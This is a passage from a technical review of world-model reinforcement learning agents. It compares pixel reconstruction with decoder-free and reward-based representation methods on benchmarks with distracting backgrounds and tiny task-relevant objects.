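| Reward does not shape the code | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Images do not shape the code | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

DreamerV2 hardly learned to play without the image signal, but removing the reward signal made little difference to how well it played. Another average, the mean score relative to a professional, did fall from 11.33 to 6.18, but that mean depends mostly on a few games in which the professional did badly. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a code not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which could explain why scores improved in 15 games.

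In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time stopping either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from predicting both reward and value (expected return). DreamerV3 again depended mainly on reconstruction. Reward and value gradients improved performance further, but only on some tasks. Hafner and colleagues conclude that future versions could pre-train on data without rewards.

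*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded data. This is an impressive result for training inside a world model, but it does not isolate the effect of reconstruction.

These ablations are strong evidence that Dreamer's encoder needs to learn from more than reward, but much weaker evidence that it needs to reconstruct pixels, because Hafner and colleagues removed the image signal without replacing it. Another dense signal might have worked as well, and R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, roughly matches DreamerV3 on standard tasks.

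### Giving reward more weight

An encoder can learn more from reward than the DreamerV2 result might suggest. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured DreamerV2's losses on simulated robot-arm tasks and found that the reward loss was about 100 times smaller than the image loss, which adds up errors over all the pixels. When they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100, the agents learned three tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle and hammering) from far less experience.

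To see why, they trained agents on one fixed set of recordings of the lever task. With the normal weight, the world model had learned that the lever moves when the arm moves. In an episode where the arm had missed, it predicted a lifted lever and the reward for lifting it. With 100 times the weight, it predicted correctly that the lever stayed down. Its code was also better for predicting the true state.

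This is consistent with the DreamerV2 ablation. At its normal weight, the reward loss barely shapes the code, so removing it has little effect. The ablation doesn't show how much the reward loss could contribute at other weights.

Ma and colleagues also removed the image loss altogether. The agents did worse and their results varied widely, even when the reward loss had a higher weight. So leaving the tiny reward loss at its old weight does not fully explain why reward-only training fails in Dreamer.

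Their method, HarmonyDream, sets the weights automatically. For the image, reward and prediction losses $L_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1 + \sigma_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a learned positive number. A small loss gets a small $\sigma_i$ and therefore a large weight, $1/\sigma_i$. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps this from going too far. For a reward loss of 0.01, the best weight is about 9.5, but it would be 100 if the logarithm were $\ln \sigma_i$. HarmonyDream raised Dreamer's results on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. Many of these tasks had plain backgrounds, so Dreamer's usual balance between image and reward is not the best one even where reconstruction works well.

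### World models trained without task reward

The claim that reconstruction needs no task is hard to test in an agent that is learning a task at the same time. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues removed the task from the first stage of training. Their agents explored to earn intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes for itself. The paper tests 24 such rewards in three families: curiosity methods reward surprise or uncertainty, entropy methods reward visits to unusual states, and competency methods reward behaviour with distinguishable effects. Neither these rewards nor the task's reward could change the code directly, so the choice of intrinsic reward affected only which experience the agent collected.

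They combined each kind with three ways to train the encoder. DreamerV3 reconstructs the observation. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent code to the encoder's output for the current one. To compare the two sets of features, both decoder-free methods use the loss

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.0005 \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ in one set and feature $j$ in the other. The first sum makes matching features agree. The second discourages different features from repeating the same information. An encoder that gave every observation the same code would have no correlations at all, so the first sum would be high.

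After exploration, a new policy learned the task inside the world model from predicted rewards, without collecting any experience for the task. In Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and crafts tools, the best agents explored out of curiosity and used reconstruction. They reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's reward. The entropy methods also worked best with reconstruction, while the competency methods did better with the decoder-free encoders.

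In another test, agents explored with a two-legged walker, and their world models were then tested on standing, walking and running. Reconstruction worked particularly well with curiosity and entropy methods when the observations were images. R2-Dreamer often did well when the observations were joint readings, which are already close to the true state and may leave less for reconstruction to add.

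Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise the task, and reward could now change the world model. In Craftax, the best combination was reconstruction with Never Give Up, which rewards things that are new both in the current episode and over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The 500,000 steps don't include the 5 million steps of exploration, so the method saves experience only if several tasks reuse the same exploration.

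The results support the defenders' claim that reconstruction can produce features for tasks the encoder has never trained on. They also provide the comparison missing from the Dreamer ablations, and reconstruction did somewhat better on image observations. But the decoder-free encoders also learned useful features, and the best method depended on the task and the type of observation. Keller and colleagues caution that the three methods also differ in their extra networks and loss weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of loss.

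Curiosity may help an autoencoder learn useful features in a way the reconstruction loss does not show. An autoencoder mostly encodes whatever varies most across its training images. A curious agent keeps changing the things it can affect, so those things vary more in the images it collects. If so, the exploration is partly responsible for the useful features.

### Why these benchmarks suit reconstruction

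Echchahed and Castro say reconstruction is most likely to fail when images contain a lot of irrelevant detail and the relevant features fill only a small part of them. Most of the tasks above have neither problem. In the standard walker and cheetah tasks, the scenery is plain and the agent's body is the largest thing that moves. The decoder can store an unchanging background in its weights, so the code can leave it out. Most of what remains to encode is the position of the body, which the policy needs anyway. Low reconstruction error and a useful code therefore go together on these tasks, but when the background moves, the error can be low even if the code is not useful.

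*DreamingV2* (2022) also treats these benchmarks as visually easy. It contrasts the two-dimensional movements of the cheetah and walker with its own five robot-arm tasks, where the agent must interpret complex three-dimensional scenes.

Atari games have simple graphics too, but small objects matter more in them. DreamerV2 therefore needed a KL weight of 0.1 for Atari and 1 for continuous control. Hafner and colleagues explain that complex scenes need a stronger penalty to remove unnecessary detail, while games in which single pixels matter need a weaker one. DreamerV3 uses a weight of 0.1 on the code everywhere and switches the penalty off whenever the KL term is below 1 nat, so the same settings work for both.

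Even with the lower weight, DreamerV2 did clearly worse than agents without a world model on one Atari game, Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction gave the encoder too little training signal to represent the ball, which is the most important object in the game but covers only one pixel.

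## Experiments that add irrelevant detail to the image

Standard control benchmarks suit reconstruction because little besides the agent's body moves. Researchers can remove this advantage by taking a task that agents already solve, such as making a simulated cheetah run, and playing a video behind the cheetah. The physics, actions and rewards stay the same, so any drop in score must come from the images.

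Stone, Ramirez and colleagues built the best-known collection of such tests, the Distracting Control Suite, in 2021. It takes tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and adds natural videos in the background, changes to the colour of the agent's body, and camera movement during the episode. Freed and colleagues used all three distractors at the easy level, with four videos for training and four others for testing, but many other studies change only the background. As a result, scores for the same task often can't be compared across papers.

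The timing of the distractors also matters. In most of the experiments below, they are present from the start, so the agent has to learn the task despite them. Wang and colleagues trained their agent in a fixed, clean scene and changed the background only for the test, which measures zero-shot transfer. Their method splits the code into content and style. It scored 821 on the walking task with easy video backgrounds but 444 with hard ones, even though its training had included copies of the images with random photographs blended in.

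### Why a moving background lowers the score

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, tested whether a busy background uses up a model's capacity. They trained Dreamer on the cheetah task with its usual number of parameters, half as many and twice as many. On a plain background, size made little difference. With driving videos covering 83% of the pixels, all three models did much worse, but larger models did better than smaller ones. The task requires the same information in both cases, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the background took up most of the capacity.

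They also compared different kinds of background. These are the average scores, with the method that Fu and colleagues propose, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), in the last column:

| Task | Dreamer, white noise | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand on one leg | 770 | 184 | 596 |
| Run on two legs | 738 | 520 | 625 |
| Run as a cheetah | 755 | 326 | 557 |

On a plain background, Dreamer scored 728 on the two-legged running task and 876 on the cheetah task. Compared with these scores, white noise did little harm on the first task and some on the second. Videos did much more harm than white noise. The linear theory predicts this because a passing car or a change in daylight alters many pixels together, while white noise changes each pixel independently.

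Dreamer agents trained with driving videos in the background scored about the same when Fu and colleagues replaced those with videos of people walking dogs. On the cheetah task, adding the dog videos cut the score from 876 to 21 for an agent trained on a plain background, and from 755 to 227 for one trained on white noise. Varied training backgrounds evidently help a lot with transfer, but they didn't make Dreamer good at the task.

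### Redrawing only the relevant pixels

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) tested whether the problem is redrawing pixels at all or redrawing the wrong ones, by giving the decoder different pictures to redraw.

They began with an agent that had no decoder. It used soft actor-critic (SAC) and two extra losses on its code $z$:

$$\left(z_{t+1} - \hat{P}(z_t,a_t)\right)^2 + \left(r_t - \hat{R}(\hat{P}(z_t,a_t))\right)^2.$$

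The network $\hat{P}$ predicts the next code from the current code and action, and $\hat{R}$ predicts the reward from that predicted code. An encoder could reduce the loss for code prediction to zero by giving every image the same code, but the loss for reward prediction would stay high unless the reward never changed. When Tomar and colleagues removed reward prediction, the codes collapsed in this way and performance dropped. The critic still trained the encoder, but they argue that the critic's estimates are too noisy early in training to help much when the images contain distractors.

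The complete agent performed almost as well with driving videos in the background as without them. Tomar and colleagues then tested two versions with an added decoder. The first reconstructed the whole image, including the video, and performed worse than the agent with no decoder. The second reconstructed only the parts that mattered for the task, which the researchers had marked out, and performed much better than the first. Pixel reconstruction can therefore be a good training signal when it is limited to the relevant parts of the image.

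Tomar and colleagues treat the second version as an upper limit for reconstruction methods, because no method that has to find the relevant pixels itself could have a better image to reconstruct. But even this version failed on one of the six tasks, *Reacher Easy*, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that appears in a different place each episode. They don't explain the failure. In a related experiment, the relevant picture was the robot on a black background, and a similar picture here may have left out the target. Or the target may have been included but covered too few pixels to affect the loss much.

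### DBC: distances based on reward

If nobody can mark the relevant pixels, the agent has to learn what matters from the reward. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) proposed deep bisimulation for control (DBC). DBC replaces bisimulation's all-or-nothing groups with distances, so observations that lead to similar rewards now and later get similar codes.

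During training, DBC takes pairs of observations from stored experience, along with the actions and rewards that followed. A learned model predicts a distribution over the next code for each observation. The encoder then minimises

$$\left(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\!\left(\hat{P}(\cdot|z_i,a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot|z_j,a_j)\right)\right)^2,$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution would have to move to match another. For example, suppose two observations bring rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, and the predicted distributions of their next codes are 2 apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the codes should be $0.5 + 1.98 = 2.48$ apart. If two frames show the same posture against different backgrounds, and the agent takes the same action in both, the rewards match and the predictions should match too. The target distance is then zero, and training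 removes the background from the code.

The loss compares two states under the actions the agent took, while strict bisimulation compares them under every action. Two frames with the same posture but different actions can therefore get a target above zero, which adds noise to training.

Zhang and colleagues prove that grouping observations within a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the optimal value by at most

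$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest error in the learned distances and $c$ is the weight given to the future in the true distance. The bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both $\gamma$ and $c$ are 0.99, no two states can be more than 1 apart and no return can exceed 100. Even with perfect distances, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible return. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work with very accurate distances, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy in practice.

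SLAC, which reconstructs images, generally did best on plain backgrounds. When coloured circles drifted around behind the agent, DBC kept its performance while the other methods got worse, and it substantially outperformed them with natural videos. A policy trained with the circles also worked with the videos. Zhang and colleagues reused the encoder from the walking task for standing and running, which succeeded because those rewards depend on much the same things. They expect such an encoder to fail for picking up objects, since training on the walking reward doesn't teach it to represent them.

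Another experiment tested DBC in CARLA, a driving simulator whose scenes include clouds, shadows and buildings. The car had to travel as far as possible along a busy highway, with five cameras giving a 300-degree view. DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, another agent that predicts rewards and future codes. It passed 100 metres in 24% of episodes, compared with 12% and 17% for the others. Versions of the agent that replaced the bisimulation loss with a reconstruction or contrastive loss did poorly. The comparison used only three seeds, and a 24% success rate is still low.

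DBC has performed poorly in later tests. Tomar and colleagues' agent, which predicts rewards and codes but has no distance loss, outperformed DBC's published results, although the two agents also differ in other ways. When Freed and colleagues ran DBC with all three distractors of the Distracting Control Suite, it averaged 68 out of 1,000, the lowest score of any method they compared. The moving camera and changing colours may partly explain the low score. Freed and colleagues also describe bisimulation distances as brittle and sensitive to their settings.

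### Task Informed Abstractions: two models for one image

TIA keeps the decoder but adds a separate code for the irrelevant parts of the image. It trains two world models side by side, a task model with the code $z^+$ and a distractor model with the code $z^-$.

Each model draws a complete image, and a learned mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, combines the two:

$$\hat{o} = M \odot \hat{o}^+ + (1-M) \odot \hat{o}^-.$$

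Both models learn from the error in the combined image, so the task model doesn't have to reconstruct anything that the distractor model already covers. The task model also learns to predict the reward. A separate predictor learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's code, $z^-$, while the distractor model learns to make this predictor fail. This should move information about the reward from $z^-$ to the task model's code, $z^+$, which is the only code the policy uses.

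A distractor model that encoded nothing would satisfy these losses, because its code couldn't be used to predict the reward and the task model could redraw the whole image by itself. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second decoder that redraws the whole image from $z^-$. To minimize this decoder's error, the distractor model has to encode as much of the image as possible.

In the table above, TIA outscored Dreamer on all three tasks with driving videos, although its two models together had no more parameters than Dreamer's one. With only five seeds, the difference was clear for standing on one leg (p = 0.014) and borderline for the other two tasks (p = 0.052 and 0.061). Fu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the 737 background videos, which repeatedly exposed the model to unfamiliar scenes. With just 16 videos, the variation shrank and TIA was clearly ahead on the cheetah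 task. Predicting the reward from the distractor code worked no better than always guessing the average, so the separation worked as planned.

The researchers also tried six Atari games in which earlier world models had done badly. TIA improved greatly on DreamerV2 in three of them, including *Robotank*, where its task model redrew the crosshair and radar but left out surface textures. This is useful evidence because the irrelevant detail was already in the games rather than added by the researchers.

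If TIA's distractor model reconstructs the whole image by itself, the policy receives a nearly useless code and acts at random. If the task model reconstructs the whole image, TIA becomes a smaller version of Dreamer. Preventing both failures takes careful tuning, and the weight on the distractor model's own reconstruction ranged from 0.25 for the two-legged walker to 2.5 for the finger that spins an object.

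TIA also assumes that relevant and irrelevant things evolve independently. Fu and colleagues ensured this in one environment, where the agent had to move a blue block to a goal among similar-looking blocks, by turning off collisions between the blocks. If another block could knock the blue one off course, it would no longer be a distractor. Fu and colleagues argue that the task model would then represent it, because a collision affects the reward. This may work when collisions are frequent, but it is less certain for an object that rarely matters, since training would provide little signal that it belongs in $z^+$.

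### TaskSense: masking the image before encoding

In TIA, both encoders receive the whole image. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) modifies DreamerV3 so that much of the background never reaches the encoder.

TaskSense divides each 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid. Before the image is encoded, a small network uses the previous latent state to assign each square a probability of being important. During training, the method draws a random mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the unimportant squares. The encoder also receives the mask as an extra channel, because otherwise a dark pixel could belong to either a dark object or a masked bright one. The decoder reconstructs only the masked image.

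A penalty on the average probability keeps the mask small. By itself, this would favour blacking out the whole image, since a black image is also very easy to redraw. TaskSense therefore includes an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to predict the agent's action from the change between two encoded images. The mask has to leave enough of the agent visible for the network to make this prediction. In the cheetah task, the mask had its largest values on the legs and suppressed even the torso.

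Islam and Huber tested the method with and without distracting backgrounds:

| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distracting | DreamerV3, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Run as a cheetah | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hop on one leg | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Stand on two legs | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walk on two legs | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
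| Run on two legs | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense did better than DreamerV3 on every task with distractors, though both failed at hopping and did badly with the pole. On plain backgrounds, its average was 9% lower, which Islam and Huber describe as matching DreamerV3. But its score on running was much lower, at 474 compared with 724. Masking probably removed something useful for running or made the task harder to learn.

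Each part of the method was tested by removing it in the cheetah and walking tasks with distractors. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, performance dropped substantially and the mask spread out over the image. Replacing the random masks with fixed probabilities also lowered performance a lot. Making the decoder reconstruct the full image lowered it less, so the mask on the input seems to have contributed more than the change in the decoder's target.

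The TaskSense experiments replaced the background with a random video frame at every step, which Islam and Huber regard as harder than a normal video. But it could be easier for a model that predicts the future. Misra and colleagues found that diamonds jumping to random places harmed forward modelling less than diamonds moving along fixed paths. The camera and body colours did not change, so these results don't show how well TaskSense would perform on the full suite.

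The bigger concern is that the inverse-dynamics loss can miss objects that matter for the task but that the agent doesn't move. In *Reacher Easy*, the agent's actions don't move the target, so the target doesn't help predict those actions. The same was true of the falling fruit in Rakelly and colleagues' *catcher* game. None of TaskSense's six tasks has a target of this kind. Reward prediction could still teach the encoder about such an object, but only if the mask leaves it visible. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the method equates what predicts actions with what matters for the task.

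### VIBES: finding what the code lacks

Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, also builds on Dreamer, but it drops the decoder and uses a second predictor to find missing information. It maximises, summed over time,

$$\log \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, o_{<t}, a_{<t})} + \log p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Two networks predict the next code. The world model $p$ receives only the current code and action, while the adversary $q$ also receives every earlier image, code and action. If the adversary predicts better, the images must have contained useful information that the code left out. The encoder can remove the adversary's advantage by adding that information to the code.

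The road junction from the section on theory shows how this works. Suppose the code records whether the traffic light is green but omits the sign that lights up when a pedestrian wants to cross. The sign is on in one of every 11 green steps, and the light always turns red on the next step. From the code alone, the world model can only assign a 1-in-11 chance to red. The adversary also receives the image of the sign, so it can predict the next light exactly. The resulting gap averages about 0.30 nats per green step, and the encoder can eliminate it by adding the sign to the code. The leaves on the tree create no such gap as long as the code omits them, because seeing how they move doesn't help the adversary predict the code.

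Only the code's limited capacity pushes the encoder to omit the leaves. VIBES uses 50 latents, scales their mean values so that the squares sum to 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the code can carry at most about 190 bits per step. That is far less than a full image contains, but it isn't a tight limit for a small set of videos, since identifying one frame out of four videos of 1,000 frames each would take only 12 bits. The fixed sum of squares may matter more, because whatever share of it describes the background leaves less for everything else. Freed and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover this part of the method.

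The experiments tested VIBES with all three distractors and with background videos not used in training. They also included runs without the adversary, and with pixel reconstruction in its place. HRSSM, an earlier world model, also uses bisimulation.

| Task | DreamerV3 | HRSSM | VIBES with reconstruction | VIBES without adversary | VIBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 103 | 591 | 144 | 593 | 844 |
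| Swing up a pole | 339 | 651 | 543 | 658 | 696 |
| Run as a cheetah | 309 | 454 | 469 | 436 | 489 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 33 | 688 | 347 | 469 | 670 |
| Reach a target | 332 | 598 | 360 | 925 | 930 |
| Walk | 547 | 611 | 639 | 556 | 574 |
| Mean | 277 | 599 | 417 | 606 | 701 |

VIBES had the highest average of the methods tested and the best score on four of the six tasks. CoRe, a contrastive method, scored higher at walking (744) and spinning (713).

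Comparing the versions of VIBES tests reconstruction much more cleanly than comparing VIBES with Dreamer, because the versions share the rest of their architecture. Dropping reconstruction raised the average from 417 to 606, and adding the adversary raised it to 701, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from dropping reconstruction. But the version with reconstruction did best of the three on walking and was only slightly worse on the cheetah task, and Freed and colleagues can't yet say when reconstruction remains competitive.

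VIBES nearly solved *Reacher Easy*, the task on which redrawing only the relevant pixels had failed, with a score of 930. Freed and colleagues think that many methods favour the parts of a scene that the agent controls and so neglect the target. In VIBES, the code must predict the reward, which depends on where the target is. The version without the adversary scored 925, so reward prediction and a code free of background seem to be enough on this task. Frames with the most similar codes had different backgrounds but the same position of the arm relative to the target, sometimes with the whole arrangement rotated. The code apparently left out the absolute angle, which does not affect the best action.

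The result on realistic manipulation is less favourable. Freed and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube or turn a faucet. Each episode took place in front of one of 88 real indoor scenes, which stayed still throughout.

| Model | Learned parameters | Lift a cube | Turn a faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
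| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

The large DreamerV3 had the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.11). Freed and colleagues point out that, with six seeds per model, this doesn't show that the two are equally good. VIBES came close with less than a third of the parameters and about half as many steps in the environment. But someone who can run the larger model has no reason, based on these results, to switch to VIBES.

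The codes were very different. Freed and colleagues looked up the five nearest codes from other episodes for each frame of the cube task. In DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours showed the same indoor scene as the original frame, compared with 8% in VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 had clearly encoded the background, yet it performed at least as well as VIBES. A large enough model can apparently encode irrelevant detail as well as what the task requires, at least when the detail stays still and comes from a small set.

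### When reward is rare

DBC, VIBES and Tomar and colleagues' agent share a weakness because they all use reward to determine what belongs in the code. If the reward never changes, an encoder that gives every image the same code minimises all of their extra losses. In DBC, every target distance becomes zero, and in VIBES, the adversary can't predict a constant code any better than the world model can.

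Tomar and colleagues tested a sparse-reward task, catching a ball in a cup, with videos playing in the background. Reconstructing only the relevant parts of the image was enough for robust performance. They argue that reconstruction can prevent collapse during a long period without reward, but that reconstructing the whole image would fill the code with distractors. The researchers again marked the relevant parts themselves, and how an agent could find them on its own remains an open question.

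TIA has a similar problem at the start of training, when a random policy earns little reward and the distractor model can take over redrawing the image before there is enough reward to identify what matters. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty on reward information in the distractor code and slowly increasing the weight on the distractor model's own redrawing. Even so, the ball-and-cup task remained very hard for both Dreamer and TIA with videos in the background. TaskSense learns from the agent's actions before any reward arrives, but this signal covers only what the agent controls.

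VIBES scored 844 on the ball-and-cup task, so a method based on reward can work even when reward is sparse. The adversary was especially helpful here, since the version without it scored 593. A task where the agent almost never succeeds by chance would be a much harder test.

### From added videos to real scenes

Researchers know that an added background is irrelevant, so they can replace the video, keep everything else the same and attribute the change in score to the background. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that irrelevant movement can harm an encoder trained by reconstruction. DMC-VB's probe results also support this, because an autoencoder's code gave accurate pictures but poor estimates of the state.

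Real backgrounds are rarely as separate from the task as a video that plays regardless of what the agent does. A person may step aside for a robot, and methods that assume the background changes independently of the agent may then put the person in the wrong code. Experiments with such videos can't reveal this problem.

The benchmarks also place the robot in the middle of the picture. Tomar and colleagues found that training on randomly cropped images worked very well with distractors, because cropping removed background and never the robot. On the cheetah and walking tasks, the average score with cropping was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.30 when they moved the robot off-centre and 0.23 when they zoomed out. Flipping the images, which removes no background, scored 0.27 in the original setting, 0.29 with the robot off-centre and 0.23 zoomed out. The uncertainties are large, but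 cropping's advantage over flipping disappeared when the robot was off-centre or smaller.

How much a background changes, and how often the agent has seen it before, may matter more than how realistic it looks. The manipulation test used realistic indoor pictures, but they didn't move, and the same 88 appeared in training and testing. The large DreamerV3 handled them well, although a few moving videos had reduced its score at spinning an object to 33 points. CARLA is closer to an ordinary outdoor scene, with traffic that affects the task and clouds that don't, but it is still a simulator. DBC, TIA, TaskSense and VIBES were all introduced without tests on a physical robot.

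## Experiments in which the decisive object is small

Instead of adding a busy background, researchers can shrink the object that matters, such as the target a robot arm has to touch. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found that Dreamer's decoder often failed to draw small or thin objects in their correct positions, which they called "object vanishing". They blame the pixel loss, because small objects contribute little to it. Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE had similarly failed to reproduce the road tiles.

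### Dreamer without its decoder

Okada and Taniguchi chose five simulated tasks in which vanishing objects were a serious problem. In three, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, move a two-jointed arm to a small target, or turn a hinged finger until its tip reaches a small target. In the other two, which resemble factory work, a robot arm has to move its hand to a goal position or push a millimetre-sized connector into a socket.

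Their agent, also called Dreaming, trains its policy as Dreamer does but replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss. They compared it with Dreamer, with Dreamer using the contrastive loss from its own paper, and with DrQ and RAD, which have no world model and learn from reward on randomly cropped images. These are the average scores after 500,000 steps, or 100,000 for the ball:

| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer, contrastive | Dreaming | DrQ | RAD |
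|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 698 | 609 | 925 | 882 | 792 |
| Reach a small target | 8 | 115 | 868 | 616 | 783 |
| Turn a finger to a small target | 264 | 222 | 752 | 270 | 303 |
| Move the hand to a goal | 652 | 592 | 845 | 633 | 642 |
| Insert a connector | 169 | 304 | 629 | 183 | 367 |

The reaching task also has an easy version with a larger target, on which Dreamer scored 947 and Dreaming 905. Dreamer could evidently control the arm, but its score fell almost to zero when the target was small. A smaller target also requires a more precise movement, which could account for part of the drop. Dreaming scored 868 on the small target, so an agent can learn that movement from images.

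To train its encoder, Dreaming starts from the code at an earlier moment and predicts the next few codes with a linear rule, $\tilde{z}_t = W_z \tilde{z}_{t-1} + W_a a_{t-1}$. It then maximises

$$\ln \frac{\exp(\tilde{z}_t^\top W e_t)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(\tilde{z}_t^\top W e')},$$

where $e_t$ is the convolutional network's output for the image at time $t$, and $e'$ runs over the outputs for all images in the batch. The loss rewards a predicted code that fits its own image better than images from other moments and episodes. The policy trains on predictions from Dreamer's usual recurrent model, and the linear rule serves only this loss. Okada and Taniguchi argue that a more flexible rule could give neighbouring moments very different codes. When they used the recurrent model in the loss as well, the score for reaching the small target fell from 868 to 232.

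Dreaming also cuts a random 64-by-64 window out of each 72-by-72 image, with separate windows for the images that supply the starting code and the images to match. Without these crops, the reaching score was 11, hardly better than Dreamer's 8. Dreamer's own contrastive loss averaged 368 over the five tasks, compared with 358 for the decoder. Removing the decoder was therefore not enough to keep the target in the code. The arm's posture may have been enough to tell the images apart, like the clock in Boxing. Okada and Taniguchi think the crops make the matching harder and so push the encoder towards more informative features. The crops also enlarge the target slightly, giving it about 27% more pixels than in a 64-by-64 image of the whole scene, but this change is probably too small to explain the difference.

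Dreaming did worse than Dreamer at walking (469 against 955), running as a cheetah (566 against 781) and hopping (78 against 172). In these tasks the camera follows the robot, so the agent has to judge its speed from the checkered floor passing underneath. When Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder on Dreaming's codes, it reproduced the cheetah without the floor pattern. The robot's posture was probably enough to distinguish the images, so the loss did little to make the encoder keep the floor. Reconstruction works better here because the floor is both large and relevant.

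*DreamingV2* tested whether the type of latent matters. DreamerV2 uses discrete latents instead of Gaussian ones, and its decoder still lost small objects. On five robot-arm tasks, agents with a decoder averaged 270 with Gaussian latents and 317 with discrete ones, while agents without a decoder averaged 349 and 424. But when both used discrete latents, the agent with a decoder was better at turning the finger to the small target, scoring 600 against 484.

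The paper also reports a rerun of the original Dreamer with several of DreamerV2's other improvements. Dreamer's score rose from 8 to 247 for reaching the small target and from 264 to 533 for turning the finger, so an agent with a decoder can sometimes learn these tasks. The standard deviation for reaching was 392, larger than the average score, so the agent probably did well in some episodes and failed completely in others.

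### Bits, loss or resolution

An agent may act as if a small object were absent for three reasons that can't be told apart from its scores. The code may have too few bits to describe the object. The code may have room, but encoding the object may reduce the loss too little for the encoder to learn to do it. Or the encoder may be unable to detect the object because the image has too few pixels or a network layer merges the object with its surroundings.

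The loss is the most likely cause of the failure on the reaching task. A shortage of bits is unlikely, because picking out one pixel in a 64-by-64 image takes 12 bits, and DreamerV2's code, with 32 latents of 32 possible values each, can hold up to 160. Its decoder still lost small objects. The resolution was also sufficient, since Dreaming learned to reach the target from 64-by-64 windows.

In a VAE, the effects of the number of bits and the reconstruction loss are harder to separate because the KL term penalizes every bit. By the variance threshold for linear autoencoders, weighting an object's error ten times as heavily has the same effect on whether the object is kept as dividing $\beta$ by ten. But lowering $\beta$ also makes the model keep more detail of every other kind. A test that isolates the effect of the reconstruction loss would change only that loss and keep the code, the KL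 weight and the encoder the same.

### R2-Dreamer and DMC-Subtle

R2-Dreamer comes close to such a test. Morihira and colleagues kept DreamerV3's latent code, KL weights and policy training, and replaced only the image loss. The encoder turns each image into a list of features $e$. The recurrent model combines $e$ with its memory to produce the latent code, and a linear layer maps the code to another list, $k$, of the same length. The method rescales every feature in both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch of 16 sequences of 64 frames. It then minimises the correlation loss that Keller and colleagues used for both of their decoder-free agents.

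The first sum in that loss, $\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2$, makes the code predict each image feature. Here $C_{ii}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ of $k$ and feature $i$ of $e$. The second sum, the redundancy-reduction term, discourages features from repeating one another. Because $e$ is treated as a fixed target, the encoder learns from the loss only through the latent code. The encoder also learns from predicting rewards and future codes, as in DreamerV3.

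The rescaling probably explains why this loss preserves information about small objects better. Suppose one image feature tracks a target of four pixels and another tracks the colour of a wall. After rescaling, both have the same variance, so either feature adds 1 to the first sum if the code has no information about it. In a pixel loss, the wall could count hundreds of times more than the target. However, the loss can only preserve features that the encoder already computes, so another signal, such as the reward, may be needed to train the encoder to detect the target.

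Morihira and colleagues built a benchmark, DMC-Subtle, by shrinking the important objects in five standard control tasks until they covered only a few pixels. The areas below assume that the factors apply to the objects' widths:

| Task | What shrinks | New size | New area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | Ball | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| Swing up a pole | Width of the pole | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Turn a finger to a target | Target | 1/2 | 1/4 |
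| Move a point to the centre | Point | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| Reach a target | Target | 1/3 | 1/9 |

In the ball task, they also thinned the string to a twelfth of its width. In the point task, they removed the picture of the goal, which is always in the same place.

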